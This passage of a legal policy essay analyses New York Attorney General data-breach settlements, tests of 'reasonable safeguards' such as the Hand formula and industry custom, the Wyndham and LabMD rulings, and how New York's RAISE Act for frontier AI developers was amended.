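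The office could also use an outside standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a detailed set of industry rules that companies handling card payments are expected to follow. Johnston, Falcon and Johnson, in *Here Comes the Fashion (Cybersecurity) Police*, describe the failings over card data, monitoring and incident response as departures from that standard. State AG Report's *AG James Secures $1.9 Million Settlement with Online Retailer For Security Breach* says that an investigator approved by the card industry had concluded that Zoetop did not comply, although the review was limited and the company did not fully cooperate. SHEIN later told The Record, in *New York AG's SHEIN Haul*, that it had "fully cooperated" with the Attorney General. Both statements could be true, since they concern different investigations.

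The most solid findings probably concern Zoetop's statements after the breach. It announced that the breach had affected 6.42 million customers, but that figure counted only people who had placed an order with SHEIN, not everyone whose login details the attackers had taken. It never alerted the holders of more than 32.5 million other accounts, 255,294 of them New York residents. It also claimed to have seen no evidence that anyone had taken card information, although its payment processor had already reported that customers' cards were for sale on the dark web, and its security consultants had found that the attackers had altered its payment code.

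The office could test these statements against reports that Zoetop had already received, so it did not need to decide how much security was reasonable. Davis Wright Tremaine warns companies to be very careful with the phrase "no evidence", including when they lack the logs to know. The same warning would apply to an AI developer that reported no evidence of a dangerous capability after testing too weak to find one.

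Zoetop handled the ROMWE accounts badly too. It found the stolen passwords in June 2020 and reset them, but Johnston and colleagues report that it told customers only that their password had "a low security level" and might be at risk. It did not tell them about the theft until December. By then the legislature had extended the state's notification law to cover usernames and passwords, and the Attorney General treated the theft of a poorly hashed password as theft of the password itself. The SHIELD Act's notification rules are therefore relevant to the case, although its security duty is not.

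In the Zoetop case, the office reached detailed conclusions about technical safeguards without a general security duty to rely on. A company that promises less is harder to catch this way, even if its security is just as bad.

### Illuminate Education: an old key and two old warnings

Illuminate Education makes web-based software that schools use to collect and analyse student information. In the assurance of November 2025, the New York Attorney General and the state Education Department described an attack on the company's Amazon cloud accounts. On 27 and 28 December 2021 attackers tried five sets of stolen access keys. The fifth set belonged to an employee who had left years earlier, but it still worked and had enough privileges to reach student records. By 8 January the attackers had copied hundreds of unencrypted database backups, with information on about 1.7 million current and former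 New York students. The data included disability records, disciplinary records and test scores.

The office and the department found unreasonable security in six areas: access controls, encryption, monitoring, fixing vulnerabilities, deleting old data and investigating the breach. The assurance cites laws other than the SHIELD Act, though the wording would fit a SHIELD Act case. The main one is Education Law section 2-d, which, with its regulations, governs contractors that receive student data. The law and regulations require "reasonable administrative, technical and physical safeguards", almost the same words as section 899-bb, but also impose specific duties, such as encrypting stored student data. The assurance also cites violations of section 349 and Executive Law section 63. Connecticut, which settled alongside New York and California, acted under its own student data privacy law, according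 to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025).

New York did not explain why it left out section 899-bb, but the law may not have fit the case. The assurance's list of stolen data includes none of the sensitive items in the 2019 definition of private information. Illuminate could also have argued that section 899-bb applies to businesses that own or license data, and that it was only holding the schools' records for them. The case is therefore, like Zoetop's, an example of the same reasoning under a different law.

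According to the findings, a security vendor warned Illuminate in January 2020 and again in February 2021 that many user accounts on an internal server seemed to be inactive and that many passwords never expired. The vendor rated this a "High risk", which it defined as a malicious event being highly likely and potentially having severe or catastrophic effects. It recommended procedures for deleting unneeded accounts, but Illuminate did not fully adopt them until after the breach.

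An ignored warning is powerful evidence because it answers the objection that a regulator is judging with hindsight. Nearly two years before the attack, an expert vendor had identified the problem, rated it and suggested what to do. But the vendor had assessed Illuminate's internal, non-cloud systems, while the attackers got into its cloud accounts. The warning shows that the company knew it was bad at closing old accounts, not that anyone had told it about this particular key. It seems fair to expect Illuminate to have checked its cloud accounts for the same problem, particularly since they held the student records, but this still requires an inference from one system to another, as it did with EyeMed.

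The monitoring finding is more closely connected to the harm. Illuminate had partly enabled an Amazon threat detection tool in the affected account. Between 27 December and 2 January the tool recorded 44 unusual events, all apparently connected to the attackers, and rated 42 of them as medium severity. Nobody at Illuminate reviewed them. The attackers kept copying data until 8 January, when they began deleting things and staff noticed within hours. If someone had read the alerts by 2 January, they might have prevented almost a week of theft.

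Some of the other lapses may have had nothing to do with the breach. Three of the five keys had at some time been written directly into the company's source code, where anyone who could read the code could see them. But Illuminate never established how the attackers had obtained the keys, and it told investigators that it had found no evidence of an intrusion into the code repository. The office also criticized the company for its delay in dealing with serious problems found after the attack. In April 2022 a new security assessment gave Illuminate an A- but identified several high-risk vulnerabilities, which the company did not enter in its tracking system until July.

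The office also faulted Illuminate for failing to investigate the breach completely. The company first told schools that the breach affected about 1.1 million New York students. In 2023, under new owners, it discovered that its analysis had been incomplete and that the true figure was about 1.7 million. The office did not suggest in the assurance that the company had deliberately understated the number.

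Illuminate had also made unusually specific promises. Its contracts with New York school districts required it to encrypt student information, close departing employees' accounts automatically, keep credentials out of source code and fix known vulnerabilities promptly. The office could check each promise against what the company had done, which was much easier than checking EyeMed's vague promise about industry standards. If an AI developer publishes similarly specific commitments about its testing, an enforcer will have much less need to establish what testing would have been reasonable.

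### OrthopedicsNY and 23andMe

In December 2025 the office settled with OrthopedicsNY, a medical practice in the Albany area. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $500,000 from Capital Region Health Care Provider* reports that in 2023 attackers logged in remotely with compromised credentials and downloaded unencrypted files on about 656,000 patients and employees. For about 110,000 of them, the files included a social security, driver's licence or passport number.

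The office found that the practice had not used multi-factor authentication for remote access, encrypted sensitive patient data or regularly carried out appropriate risk assessments. The office had not included the last failing in its EyeMed findings, but by the end of 2025 it was treating the absence of regular assessments as a failing in its own right. The announcement doesn't explain what an appropriate assessment would have covered.

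The case against 23andMe, which sells genetic tests to consumers, was much larger. A breach it disclosed in October 2023 affected 6.9 million people, including 305,245 New Yorkers, and some of their data appeared for sale on the dark web. New York's attorney general and 42 others investigated and concluded that the company had "unreasonable data security practices", as quoted in WSHU's *NY, CT reach settlement with 23andMe for genetic data breach* (2026).

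The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $18 Million From 23andMe*, from July 2026, lists the company's security failures. 23andMe had not protected accounts against attackers using stolen login details, which it could have done by requiring multi-factor authentication or rejecting passwords known to have leaked. It had not properly limited the rate of login attempts, monitored for breaches or fixed known vulnerabilities. It also failed to investigate unusual patterns, including a massive spike in login attempts.

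This kind of attack, called credential stuffing, was already known. Criminals collect usernames and passwords stolen from one site and try them automatically on others. In 2022, Davis Wright Tremaine mentioned the Attorney General's business guide to credential stuffing, so 23andMe could have read the office's views before its breach.

The coalition also faulted 23andMe for failing to review and test its design features properly. This finding concerns how a product can be misused even when it works as designed. AI developers' tests for dangerous capabilities have a similar purpose. But the announcement doesn't identify the features or describe a proper test, so it offers other companies little guidance.

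23andMe first denied a breach, then blamed customers for how they had set up their accounts and used their passwords. The coalition replied, in effect, that the company could have required better protection. A company that can see logins across millions of accounts is better able than any single customer to notice this kind of attack, so it is reasonable to expect more of the company, even though customers who reuse passwords make the attack possible.

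The findings against 23andMe deserve some extra caution because the case ended in bankruptcy. The company filed in March 2025, and the states settled their claims with the bankruptcy trustee's office, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026). A bankrupt company with limited funds has less reason than a solvent one to fight over the exact wording of its failures. New York's announcement names no statute, and dozens of states with different laws joined the settlement, so it would be a mistake to count this as a SHIELD Act finding. The same caution applies to OrthopedicsNY. Its case would easily fit section 899-bb, but the announcement doesn't cite that section, and a medical practice also has duties under the federal health privacy rules.

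### Boston Children's Health Physicians and its IT provider

Boston Children's Health Physicians (BCHP), a network of pediatric practices in New York and Connecticut, relied on the IT company XTIUM for network security. In August 2024 hackers got into XTIUM's systems and from there reached the networks of 18 of its clients. They stole the records of about 825,000 New Yorkers from BCHP. The two states' attorneys general settled with both companies in October 2026.

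Most of the findings against BCHP concern problems it already knew about. A 2023 audit had found that it lacked common security policies, standard security tools and an incident response plan, and the investigators concluded that it had not adequately dealt with these problems. BCHP's data security executives had also known for at least two years that an archive of more than a million patient billing records, which the hackers stole, was unencrypted (Ledda, 2026, *NY and CT get $2.7M settlement from health network BCHP*).

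This is a more direct case of an ignored warning than Illuminate's, because the executives knew about the same archive that the hackers later took. Encryption could have made the archive useless to the hackers unless they also got the key, although it would not have kept them out of XTIUM. BCHP could therefore be responsible for much of the damage even though the intrusion began at another company.

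XTIUM's failings were different. It had not adequately protected or monitored its staff's remote-support tool, according to the news report *Pediatric health network, vendor to pay New York $2.1 million* (2026). Investigators could not determine how the hackers had entered, which Ledda links to XTIUM's lack of procedures for detecting misuse of its systems. The finding about monitoring therefore rests partly on XTIUM's inability to find out how the hackers got in, and doesn't require proof that they used the remote-support tool.

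The attorneys general seem to have divided responsibility according to what each company controlled. BCHP decided whether to encrypt its archive, and XTIUM decided how to run its own support tool. BCHP kept its responsibilities when it hired a specialist, and its poor security did not excuse XTIUM. The 2023 audit had also found that BCHP had no program for assessing its security vendor and had not clearly established what the vendor was responsible for. Section 899-bb lists choosing capable service providers, and binding them by contract, among its examples of reasonable safeguards.

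Ledda quotes the attorneys general as finding that XTIUM had not adopted "reasonable safeguards" for the data of its customers and its employees, 200 of whom live in New York. Section 899-bb uses the same phrase, though neither news report names a statute. The employees may be important despite their small number. XTIUM could have argued that the patient records belonged to BCHP and so fell outside a duty that applies to owners and licensees of data, but it would have had a much harder time making that argument about its own staff's records.

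The HIPAA Journal's *Boston Children's Health Physicians Pays $5.15M to Settle Data Breach Lawsuit* reports that BCHP learned on 6 September 2024 that hackers had got into its vendor's systems, and that the hackers used the vendor's access to breach BCHP on 10 September. If those dates are right, BCHP had four days to cut off XTIUM's access. The attorneys general date the breach to August, though, and neither news report mentions a finding about this. The example still shows why it matters who can disconnect a compromised supplier, and how quickly. The same problem could arise for an AI developer that lets an outside company host or test an unreleased model.

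Another vendor case followed in November 2026, against Perry Johnson & Associates (PJ&A), which transcribed medical records and handled billing for health care providers. PJ&A lost data on 13.3 million patients, 4.2 million of them New Yorkers. Attackers had logged in remotely with an employee's credentials in March 2023, and the company did not require multi-factor authentication. Its security software recorded their activity but was not configured to alert anyone, according to Cybernews' *Healthcare company faces $10M penalty over failure to protect patient data*. PJ&A found out two months later, when the attackers contacted it. Like Illuminate, it had paid for a tool that detected the intruders but had not made sure that anyone would see the results.

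### The recurring grounds and the missing cases

The table below compares these cases with EyeMed's. "Finding" means the authorities treated the point as a failing. "Fact" means the point appears in the account of what happened but not among the reported failings. Known weak methods include outdated hashing, password-only remote access and unencrypted sensitive files. Long exposure means a weakness or an intrusion lasted for months or years.

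| Case | Under section 899-bb? | Known weak method | Ignored warning | Long exposure | No inventory | Poor logs or monitoring | Poor response | Misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeMed | Yes | Finding | – | Finding | – | Finding | – | Fact |
| Wegmans | Yes | Finding | Fact | Fact | Finding | Finding | – | Finding |
| Zoetop | No | Finding | – | – | Finding | Finding | Finding | Finding |
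| Illuminate | No | Finding | Finding | Finding | – | Finding | Finding | Finding |
| OrthopedicsNY | Not stated | Finding | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 23andMe | Not stated | Finding | Finding | Fact | – | Finding | – | Fact |
| BCHP | Not stated | Finding | Finding | Finding | – | – | Finding | – |
| XTIUM | Not stated | – | – | – | – | Finding | – | – |
| PJ&A | Not stated | Fact | – | Fact | – | Finding | – | – |

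Weak methods and poor monitoring come up in almost every case, whichever law the authorities used. A missing inventory comes up only twice, although it may have contributed to more of the breaches. A dash doesn't mean the company did well. A press release is much shorter than a full assurance, which is probably one reason OrthopedicsNY has a single entry and Illuminate has six. Companies also negotiate these documents and may persuade the office to leave something out.

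The bigger difficulty is that the table includes only companies that the authorities investigated and that then settled, and not even all of those. The OrthopedicsNY announcement mentions other settlements with car insurers and distributors of home security cameras, as well as a lawsuit against Allstate. If the office investigates a breach, decides that the company's safeguards were reasonable and closes the file, there is no assurance to read.

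This makes it risky to assume that the safeguards most often found missing are the most important ones. If most companies of Wegmans' size had no inventory of their cloud assets in 2021, for example, the lack of one would do little to explain why Wegmans in particular had a problem. Finding out why would require comparing companies that had breaches with similar companies that did not, and the settlements contain no such comparison.

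Poor monitoring is likely to be overrepresented for another reason. A company that detects an intruder within minutes may lose no data and have nothing to report, so the office never hears about it. The cases that reach the office will tend to involve companies that noticed late, even if monitoring is generally no worse than other kinds of protection. The pattern across the cases is therefore partly a result of how the office finds them. The individual findings aren't wrong for that reason, since Illuminate did have 44 alerts that nobody read.

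The missing cases also leave companies guessing which safeguards count as reasonable. They can learn from the settlements that keeping logs for 30 days was too little for Wegmans and that 90 days was too little for EyeMed's mailbox, but they can't find a company whose logging the office examined and accepted. The shortage of comparisons could be worse for AI developers, because only a few companies are large enough for the RAISE Act's heavier duties. If the office published its reasons for closing some investigations, developers would have at least a few examples of safeguards it considered good enough.

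## How reasonableness can be measured, and whether courts would accept it

The settlements seldom specify what safeguards would have been sufficient, so a company or judge has to use some other measure. The usual ones are published standards and official guidance, industry custom, and a comparison of a safeguard's cost with the harm it should prevent. Courts have weighed custom and cost for about a century, mostly in accident cases, but they have rarely dealt with section 899-bb.

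### Published standards and the Attorney General's guide

In April 2023 the Attorney General published a data security guide for businesses, based on the office's own investigations. Akin Gump's *New York AG Releases Data Security Guide* (2023) counts nine categories of advice. Gesser, Liebermann and colleagues, in *The New York Attorney General Issues Guidance on Data Security Best Practices*, go through the recommendations in more detail. Among other things, companies should:

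- require multi-factor authentication for administrators and for staff who log in remotely, and consider it for other staff and for customers;
- require complex passwords and check them against lists of leaked ones;
- keep an inventory of the assets that contain consumer information;
- encrypt sensitive information, and delete or disable old accounts;
- write security requirements into suppliers' contracts and monitor whether suppliers meet them;
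- secure customers' accounts quickly after an attack and tell customers accurately what happened.

Most of this advice matches a failing described in one of the settlements. For example, Wegmans had no inventory, and Illuminate left a former employee's key active.

The guide's authority is less clear. Akin Gump describes the recommendations as best practices, not legal requirements. But the office also told businesses to take the guide's reasonable steps "at a minimum", a phrase quoted in National Law Review's *New York AG Releases Guide for Businesses on Effective Data Security* (2023). The two descriptions are consistent only if the office thinks section 899-bb already requires most of what the guide recommends, and a court could disagree with that reading. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), written by a working group of a legal research institute,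 points out that guidance of this kind isn't binding. Whether a company followed it doesn't settle whether the company's safeguards were reasonable.

The guide is more useful as evidence of what a company could have known. A company that suffered a breach in 2024 would find it hard to claim that nobody had warned it about unused accounts. EyeMed, Wegmans and Illuminate could not have read the guide in time, because their security failures came to light before the office published it. Using the guide as an independent benchmark is also somewhat circular, since the same office wrote it from the same kind of investigation. Soon after publishing the guide, the office announced a $550,000 settlement with Practicefirst, a medical management company, over several failings that the guide warns against. Gesser and colleagues think this suggests the office may become less forgiving of companies that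 have not adopted its advice.

Standards written by other bodies avoid the circularity. Some, like the payment card industry's standard, require particular controls. Others, like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework, set broad goals and refer to other documents for details. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes a list of controls that it presents as a way to follow the New York guide. In 2016, California's attorney general called an earlier version, with 20 controls, the minimum for reasonable security. The Sedona Conference objects that tying the law to a fixed list of 20 is "cumbersome and static".

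An enforcer can easily check a specific control, but a list of specific controls goes out of date and will not suit every business. A general framework lasts longer but leaves the enforcer with most of the judgement to make. Ohio's law has this problem because it protects a company from some lawsuits if the company "reasonably conformed" to a recognized framework, so a court may still have to decide what is reasonable.

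A binding rule carries more weight than a voluntary standard. Under the Sedona Conference's proposal, a company that breaks a law requiring a specific control is presumed to have had unreasonable security, and usually has to show that the control wasn't worth its cost. On that approach, Part 500's multi-factor authentication rule would have made the Attorney General's case against EyeMed much easier, assuming the rule covered the mailbox, but the office did not rely on it.

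### Industry custom

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had missed the weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. Some tugs carried receivers at the time and others did not, so the owners had not broken with any custom. Judge Learned Hand thought this did not excuse them, because a whole trade might have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

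Courts have generally followed Hand in treating custom as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as conclusive evidence. That weakens any defence by EyeMed that many other companies lacked multi-factor authentication on cloud email, because those companies may have been careless too.

The Sedona Conference gives industry custom more weight against a company than in its favour. Once someone shows that a company lacked a customary control and so increased the risk of a breach, the company has to justify the omission. It might show that the custom is unwise, that its own risks are different or smaller, that it used another method at least as effective, or that the control would have cost at least as much as it was worth. A company that did follow the custom can cite this as evidence, but an enforcer can reply that the industry's standards were too low.

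A practice has to be fairly widespread before it counts as a custom. In a case about the Staten Island Ferry, a federal appeals court found that the precautions of one comparable ferry operator were not enough to establish a custom. EyeMed's use of multi-factor authentication on its own VPN is not evidence of custom, because it does not show what other companies would have done to protect a mailbox.

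This gap could matter in court. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), a company sued its service provider for negligence after a cyberattack and lost before trial, having offered no evidence of the standards ordinarily followed in the provider's industry. The decision was unpublished and concerned a private negligence claim, so a New York judge applying section 899-bb would not have to follow it. But if the Attorney General had gone to court with only the contents of paragraph 8 of the EyeMed assurance, EyeMed could have raised the same objection. The Attorney General would probably have needed an expert witness.

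Industry custom also deserves less weight when the people at risk have no dealings with the company. Customers can sometimes leave a careless industry, which gives it some reason to improve its practices. Many of the people whose records were in EyeMed's mailbox had insurance through an employer and had little say in who handled those records. Bystanders harmed by an AI model would have even less say in which company put them at risk.

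### Cost against expected harm

Hand returned to reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), after a barge broke loose while its attendant was away. He compared the burden of adequate precautions, B, with the probability that the barge would break away, P, multiplied by the loss if it did, L. The owner should be liable if B is less than P × L.

The Sedona Conference adapted this for data security by comparing a company's actual safeguards with the safeguards it would have had if it had added or changed a control:

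**B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂**

B is the burden of the safeguards, P is the probability of harm and H is the size of the harm. The subscript 1 refers to the safeguards the company had, and 2 refers to the alternative with the added control. The left side is the burden the control would add, and the right side is the expected harm it would remove. If the added burden is smaller, it was unreasonable to leave the control out.

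Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of a breach that would cause $10 million of harm. A new control would cost $50,000 a year and reduce the chance to 1%.

| | Chance of a breach each year | Harm if it happens | Expected harm each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the control | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 |
| With the control | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Difference | 4 percentage points | – | $400,000 |

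Since $50,000 is less than $400,000, the company should have adopted the control. This is true whether or not a breach has happened.

The burden includes the purchase price, staff time, interrupted work, worse service and any new risks the control creates. William Sampson, who edited the commentary, gave the example of a rural health provider considering multi-factor authentication for medical records (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Missouri Lawyers Weekly Features Shook Partner's Role in Defining Reasonable Security Practices*, 2020). The extra step might protect patients if a thief took a laptop, but it might also delay a doctor who needed a record urgently. If the control in the earlier example also cost staff and customers $360,000 a year in lost time, the total burden would be $410,000 and the company could reasonably leave the control out.

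H also has limits. The Sedona Conference counts only harm for which the law offers a remedy, and courts disagree about whether distress or loss of privacy qualifies. That disagreement could change H considerably in the EyeMed breach, where the attacker could have copied people's medical diagnoses.

The probability is usually the hardest figure to defend. If the control in the example reduced the chance of a breach from 0.5% to 0.1%, it would remove only $40,000 of expected harm, less than its $50,000 cost. Two honest experts could easily differ by that much about a rare event. The Sedona Conference replies that security specialists have several established methods for estimating likelihood, but it takes no position on whether or how a judge should apply the test without numbers. Hand later acknowledged how uncertain his formula was, but he still thought it could help identify which factor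 would decide a case.

The formula also helps show a problem with judging failings one at a time. A second control might cost $150,000 a year and, on its own, reduce the chance of a breach from 5% to 2%. It would remove $300,000 of expected harm, so it looks worth having. But if the company adopts the $50,000 control, only $100,000 of expected harm remains, which is less than the second control costs. A company with neither control was at fault for doing nothing, but an enforcer who listed both omissions as separate failings would be asking for too much.

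In the EyeMed assurance, the Attorney General did not estimate what any of the missing safeguards would have cost, how much they would have reduced the chance of a breach, or how much harm they would have prevented. The office also did not ask whether EyeMed would still have needed longer passwords once it had multi-factor authentication.

A rough comparison is possible even without numbers. Multi-factor authentication would probably have reduced P considerably for about six months' work, and removing old messages would have reduced H with little burden unless staff needed them at hand, so both findings look sound. Longer passwords are easy to require but would barely change P if the attacker used phishing, and could fail the test if they are enough of a nuisance. Better logs might reduce H by exposing an attacker sooner, but only if somebody looks at them.

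A New York court might not use the formula, because Section 899-bb does not require weighing costs against benefits. The Sedona Conference accepts that the wording of a particular law might require a different analysis. Still, it would be odd for a judge to call a safeguard reasonable without considering its cost, so I expect expert witnesses to introduce some version of the comparison.

### How much a settlement proves

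A company that settles without admitting the findings can still dispute them in any other case. According to New York Law Journal's *Data Breach Liability in New York* (2026), people suing a company for negligence may cite a SHIELD Act violation as evidence that the company did not take proper care. But they would still have to prove the violation themselves. The office would also have to prove a violation if it sued another company for the same failing.

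The possible penalties help to explain why so few companies insist on that proof. The maximum is $5,000 per violation, so a court that counted each of the 98,632 New Yorkers whose information was in EyeMed's mailbox as a separate violation could in theory have imposed about $493 million. A court would probably have imposed far less, and it isn't settled that violations should be counted this way. But EyeMed paid the Attorney General $600,000, and a company can sensibly pay that much to avoid even a small risk of a very large penalty.

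Hindsight can also distort the assessment. Once a breach has happened, it can seem to have been almost certain, which makes almost any control look worth buying. The Sedona Conference would have judges consider only the risks that the company knew about, or reasonably could have known about, at the time. Most American courts take a similar approach to defective products. The findings about Illuminate's inactive accounts and Zoetop's password method hold up fairly well on this test, because there was ample warning of both problems. The finding about EyeMed's logs is more open to the objection that it relies on hindsight, because the Attorney General offered no evidence of such warning.

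Courts also limit evidence of later repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party may not prove negligence by showing that the defendant adopted a safety measure after an accident. New York's courts have a similar rule in negligence cases. Without these rules, companies might put off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. Courts may still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a measure was feasible when the defendant denies it.

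If a judge applied that rule to a case under section 899-bb, the Attorney General could make only limited use of the improvements recorded in the EyeMed assurance's footnotes. The rule would not affect evidence of what EyeMed did before the breach, including protecting the VPN and starting work on multi-factor authentication for email.

Courts may also resist the Attorney General's reliance on privacy policies. The New York Law Journal article reports that courts have consistently rejected claims of deception based on generalized privacy policies. In *Abdale v. North Shore Long Island Jewish Health System* (2015), a New York court held that standard privacy statements do not guarantee that nobody will steal the data. Wegmans could have argued that calling security a "top priority" was no more specific than those statements. The office could answer that it was challenging a false description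 of Wegmans' practices, not a broken guarantee, but it would have a stronger case against specific promises like Illuminate's.

### Fair notice and vague orders

A company can also object that "reasonable safeguards" is too vague to enforce. Two federal appeals courts have considered that objection in cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, and their rulings seem to conflict.

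Hackers broke into the computer systems of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC claimed that they obtained payment card information from more than 619,000 consumers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Its allegations resemble the New York findings. It said Wyndham had let hotels store card details in readable text and use easily guessed passwords, kept no adequate inventory of the computers on its network, and failed to watch for malicious software that hackers had already used against it. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software developer.

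Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it what security the law required. The Third Circuit rejected this argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). A civil law that regulates business gives too little notice only if it is so vague that it amounts to "no rule or standard at all". Wyndham was entitled to know that its conduct could fall within the statute, but not to know "with ascertainable certainty" which practices the FTC thought the statute required (quoted in *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority*).

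The wording of the federal statute helped the FTC. It treats a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The court took this to mean that companies should compare costs and benefits, much as the Sedona Conference later proposed. Wyndham's history also weakened its case. After the second attack, at least, it should have realized that a court might find its security inadequate, according to National Law Review's *Third Circuit Says FTC Can Regulate Corporate Cybersecurity Policies*.

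Because Wyndham had asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, the judges had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true. They did not decide whether the company's security had been unfair.

In New York, a company could try to distinguish *Wyndham* by arguing that section 899-bb contains no comparable cost-benefit test. The Attorney General could reply that the section's fourteen examples give companies more guidance than the federal law does. That reply would probably succeed against a company like Wegmans, but would be less convincing in a dispute over whether passwords need eight characters or twelve.

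Three years later the FTC lost a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had since gone out of business. The agency had ordered it to adopt a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, according to Hunton's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Data Security Order*. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), an advocacy group that had supported Wyndham in the earlier case, quotes the court's complaint that the order "contains no prohibitions" and imposes an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

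If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying the order, the agency would need clear and convincing evidence of a violation. The court worried that a judge would have no definite standard to compare that evidence with, and might end up supervising LabMD's security program on the FTC's behalf. Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD in Challenge to FTC Data Security Enforcement* notes that the court did not decide whether LabMD's original security had been unfair.

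The decisions conflict less than they seem to, because *Wyndham* was about whether an agency could sue under a general standard, and *LabMD* was about whether it could put one into an order and punish a company for disobeying. This suggests that New York can base a settlement's findings on a general standard but should make the promises specific. A court can easily tell whether EyeMed has kept its promise to forbid shared accounts, but it would have more trouble judging whether a company had kept a general promise to maintain a reasonable security program.

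Neither decision binds New York's courts. *LabMD* may matter less for an assurance than for a lawsuit, because a company that signs an assurance has agreed to its terms. If the Attorney General won a lawsuit and asked for an injunction that repeated the words of section 899-bb, the company would have a good argument that the judge should spell out what the company had to do.

### Whether settlements form a common law

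In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC's settlements work much like a body of court decisions. Few of the agency's cases reached a judge, but lawyers studied the complaints and settlements and advised their clients accordingly. As the agency applied broad terms to one set of facts after another, companies could see fairly detailed expectations emerge. On this view, the settlements' lack of formal authority matters little, because companies treat them as authoritative.

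Much of this applies to New York. Law firms have summarized the EyeMed and Wegmans assurances for clients not involved in either case, and several findings recur across settlements. Assurances that detail the facts are more useful for this than a short press release, because a company can compare its own position with EyeMed's or Illuminate's.

Gus Hurwitz, another law professor, disagreed in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016). Common law comes from courts that hear both sides of a dispute and explain their decisions. The FTC chose its own cases and settled them on terms no court had tested. A series of such settlements can show what the agency wants, but they don't make its reading of the law correct.

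Hurwitz's objection seems right about legal authority. Judges develop a standard partly by ruling for defendants, but New York's settlements include no cases that the company won. Solove and Hartzog are probably right about how companies behave, though. A compliance officer may care more about the office's expectations than about their legal status.

Earlier settlements can also have a limited legal effect without being precedents. The Third Circuit said Wyndham should have taken warning from sources including an FTC guidebook and the agency's earlier data security cases, which had ended in consent decrees. But Kelley Drye's *FTC as Data Security Cop Affirmed* explains that the FTC's earlier settlements could not be treated as precedent. A New York court could accept the EyeMed assurance as a warning that mailboxes need strong protection and still decide for itself whether another company's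 mailbox was secure enough.

### The National General lawsuit

The Attorney General's case against the car insurer National General and its parent, Allstate, could produce the kind of ruling that the settlements lack. The office sued on 10 March 2025 over two breaches of the insurer's quoting tools. According to the office's statement, republished by Dissent (2025) in *Attorney General James Sues National General and Allstate Insurance*, the public websites automatically displayed people's full driver's licence numbers after a user entered very little information.

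Between August and November 2020, attackers used automated programs to collect the licence numbers of about 12,000 people, more than 9,100 of them New Yorkers. National General did not notice for over two months. The Attorney General's office alleges that the company then failed to tell the people affected or check whether other systems had the same weakness. A separate quoting tool for insurance agents had it, and attackers used that tool to take the numbers of about 187,000 more people, including roughly 155,000 New Yorkers. Hunton's *New York Attorney General Sues Insurance Companies Over Multiple Data Breaches* reports that the office is seeking civil penalties and a permanent injunction.

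These are allegations, but they would make a good test of section 899-bb. Both breaches happened after the security duty took effect in March 2020, and a name with a driver's licence number is private information under the statute. The claim about the agents' tool is the stronger one. Even if National General could not have foreseen the first attack, it discovered that attack before the second, and checking its other quoting tools for the same flaw seems an obvious and fairly cheap precaution. The Third Circuit made a similar point about Wyndham's repeated breaches.

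The Attorney General's office had already settled with other car insurers over weak data security. It and the Department of Financial Services together obtained $11.3 million from GEICO and Travelers, and it obtained $500,000 from Noblr. Those settlements date from late 2024, four years after the attacks on National General began, so National General could not have learned from them in time. It might even cite them as evidence that its security was typical of the industry. The Attorney General could answer with *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that an entire industry's usual practice can fall short of reasonable care.

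So far the reported rulings have been about which court should hear the case. National General and Allstate moved it to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law. Judge Lewis Kaplan sent it back to state court on 28 October 2025 (Maatman, Garippo and Underwood, *New York State (Court) Of Mind*). The state had sued under section 899-bb, the breach notification law, the bans on deceptive practices and false advertising, and Executive Law section 63. It also alleged violations of federal statutes but did not seek relief under them.

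Kaplan left the state court to decide, among other questions, whether complying with federal data security rules would protect the companies from liability under state law. This could lead to the first serious examination of the "compliant regulated entity" provision in section 899-bb. Kaplan described such questions as "inherently fact-intensive" and doubted that the answers would guide future cases. If he is right, other companies might learn more from even a full judgment about National General's quoting tools than about their own obligations.

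As of late 2026, the court does not appear to have decided whether National General's safeguards were reasonable. The New York Law Journal article said in May of that year that the statute still did not precisely define "reasonable", and it found little case law on the statute's requirements for choosing and supervising vendors. The case could also end without clarifying the standard, because the companies might settle, or the court might find that National General broke the notification law and say little about its security.

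## What New York's AI law lets the Attorney General judge

A court may eventually decide what "reasonable safeguards" means in section 899-bb, because those words are in the statute. The RAISE Act had a similar standard when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but the legislature removed that standard the following March, before the law took effect. Under the amended Act, the Attorney General can judge AI developers mainly on what they publish and whether they keep to it.

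### The standard that the legislature removed

The June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set several conditions for deploying a frontier model, including that a large developer "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The next subdivision prohibited deployment if it would create such a risk. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

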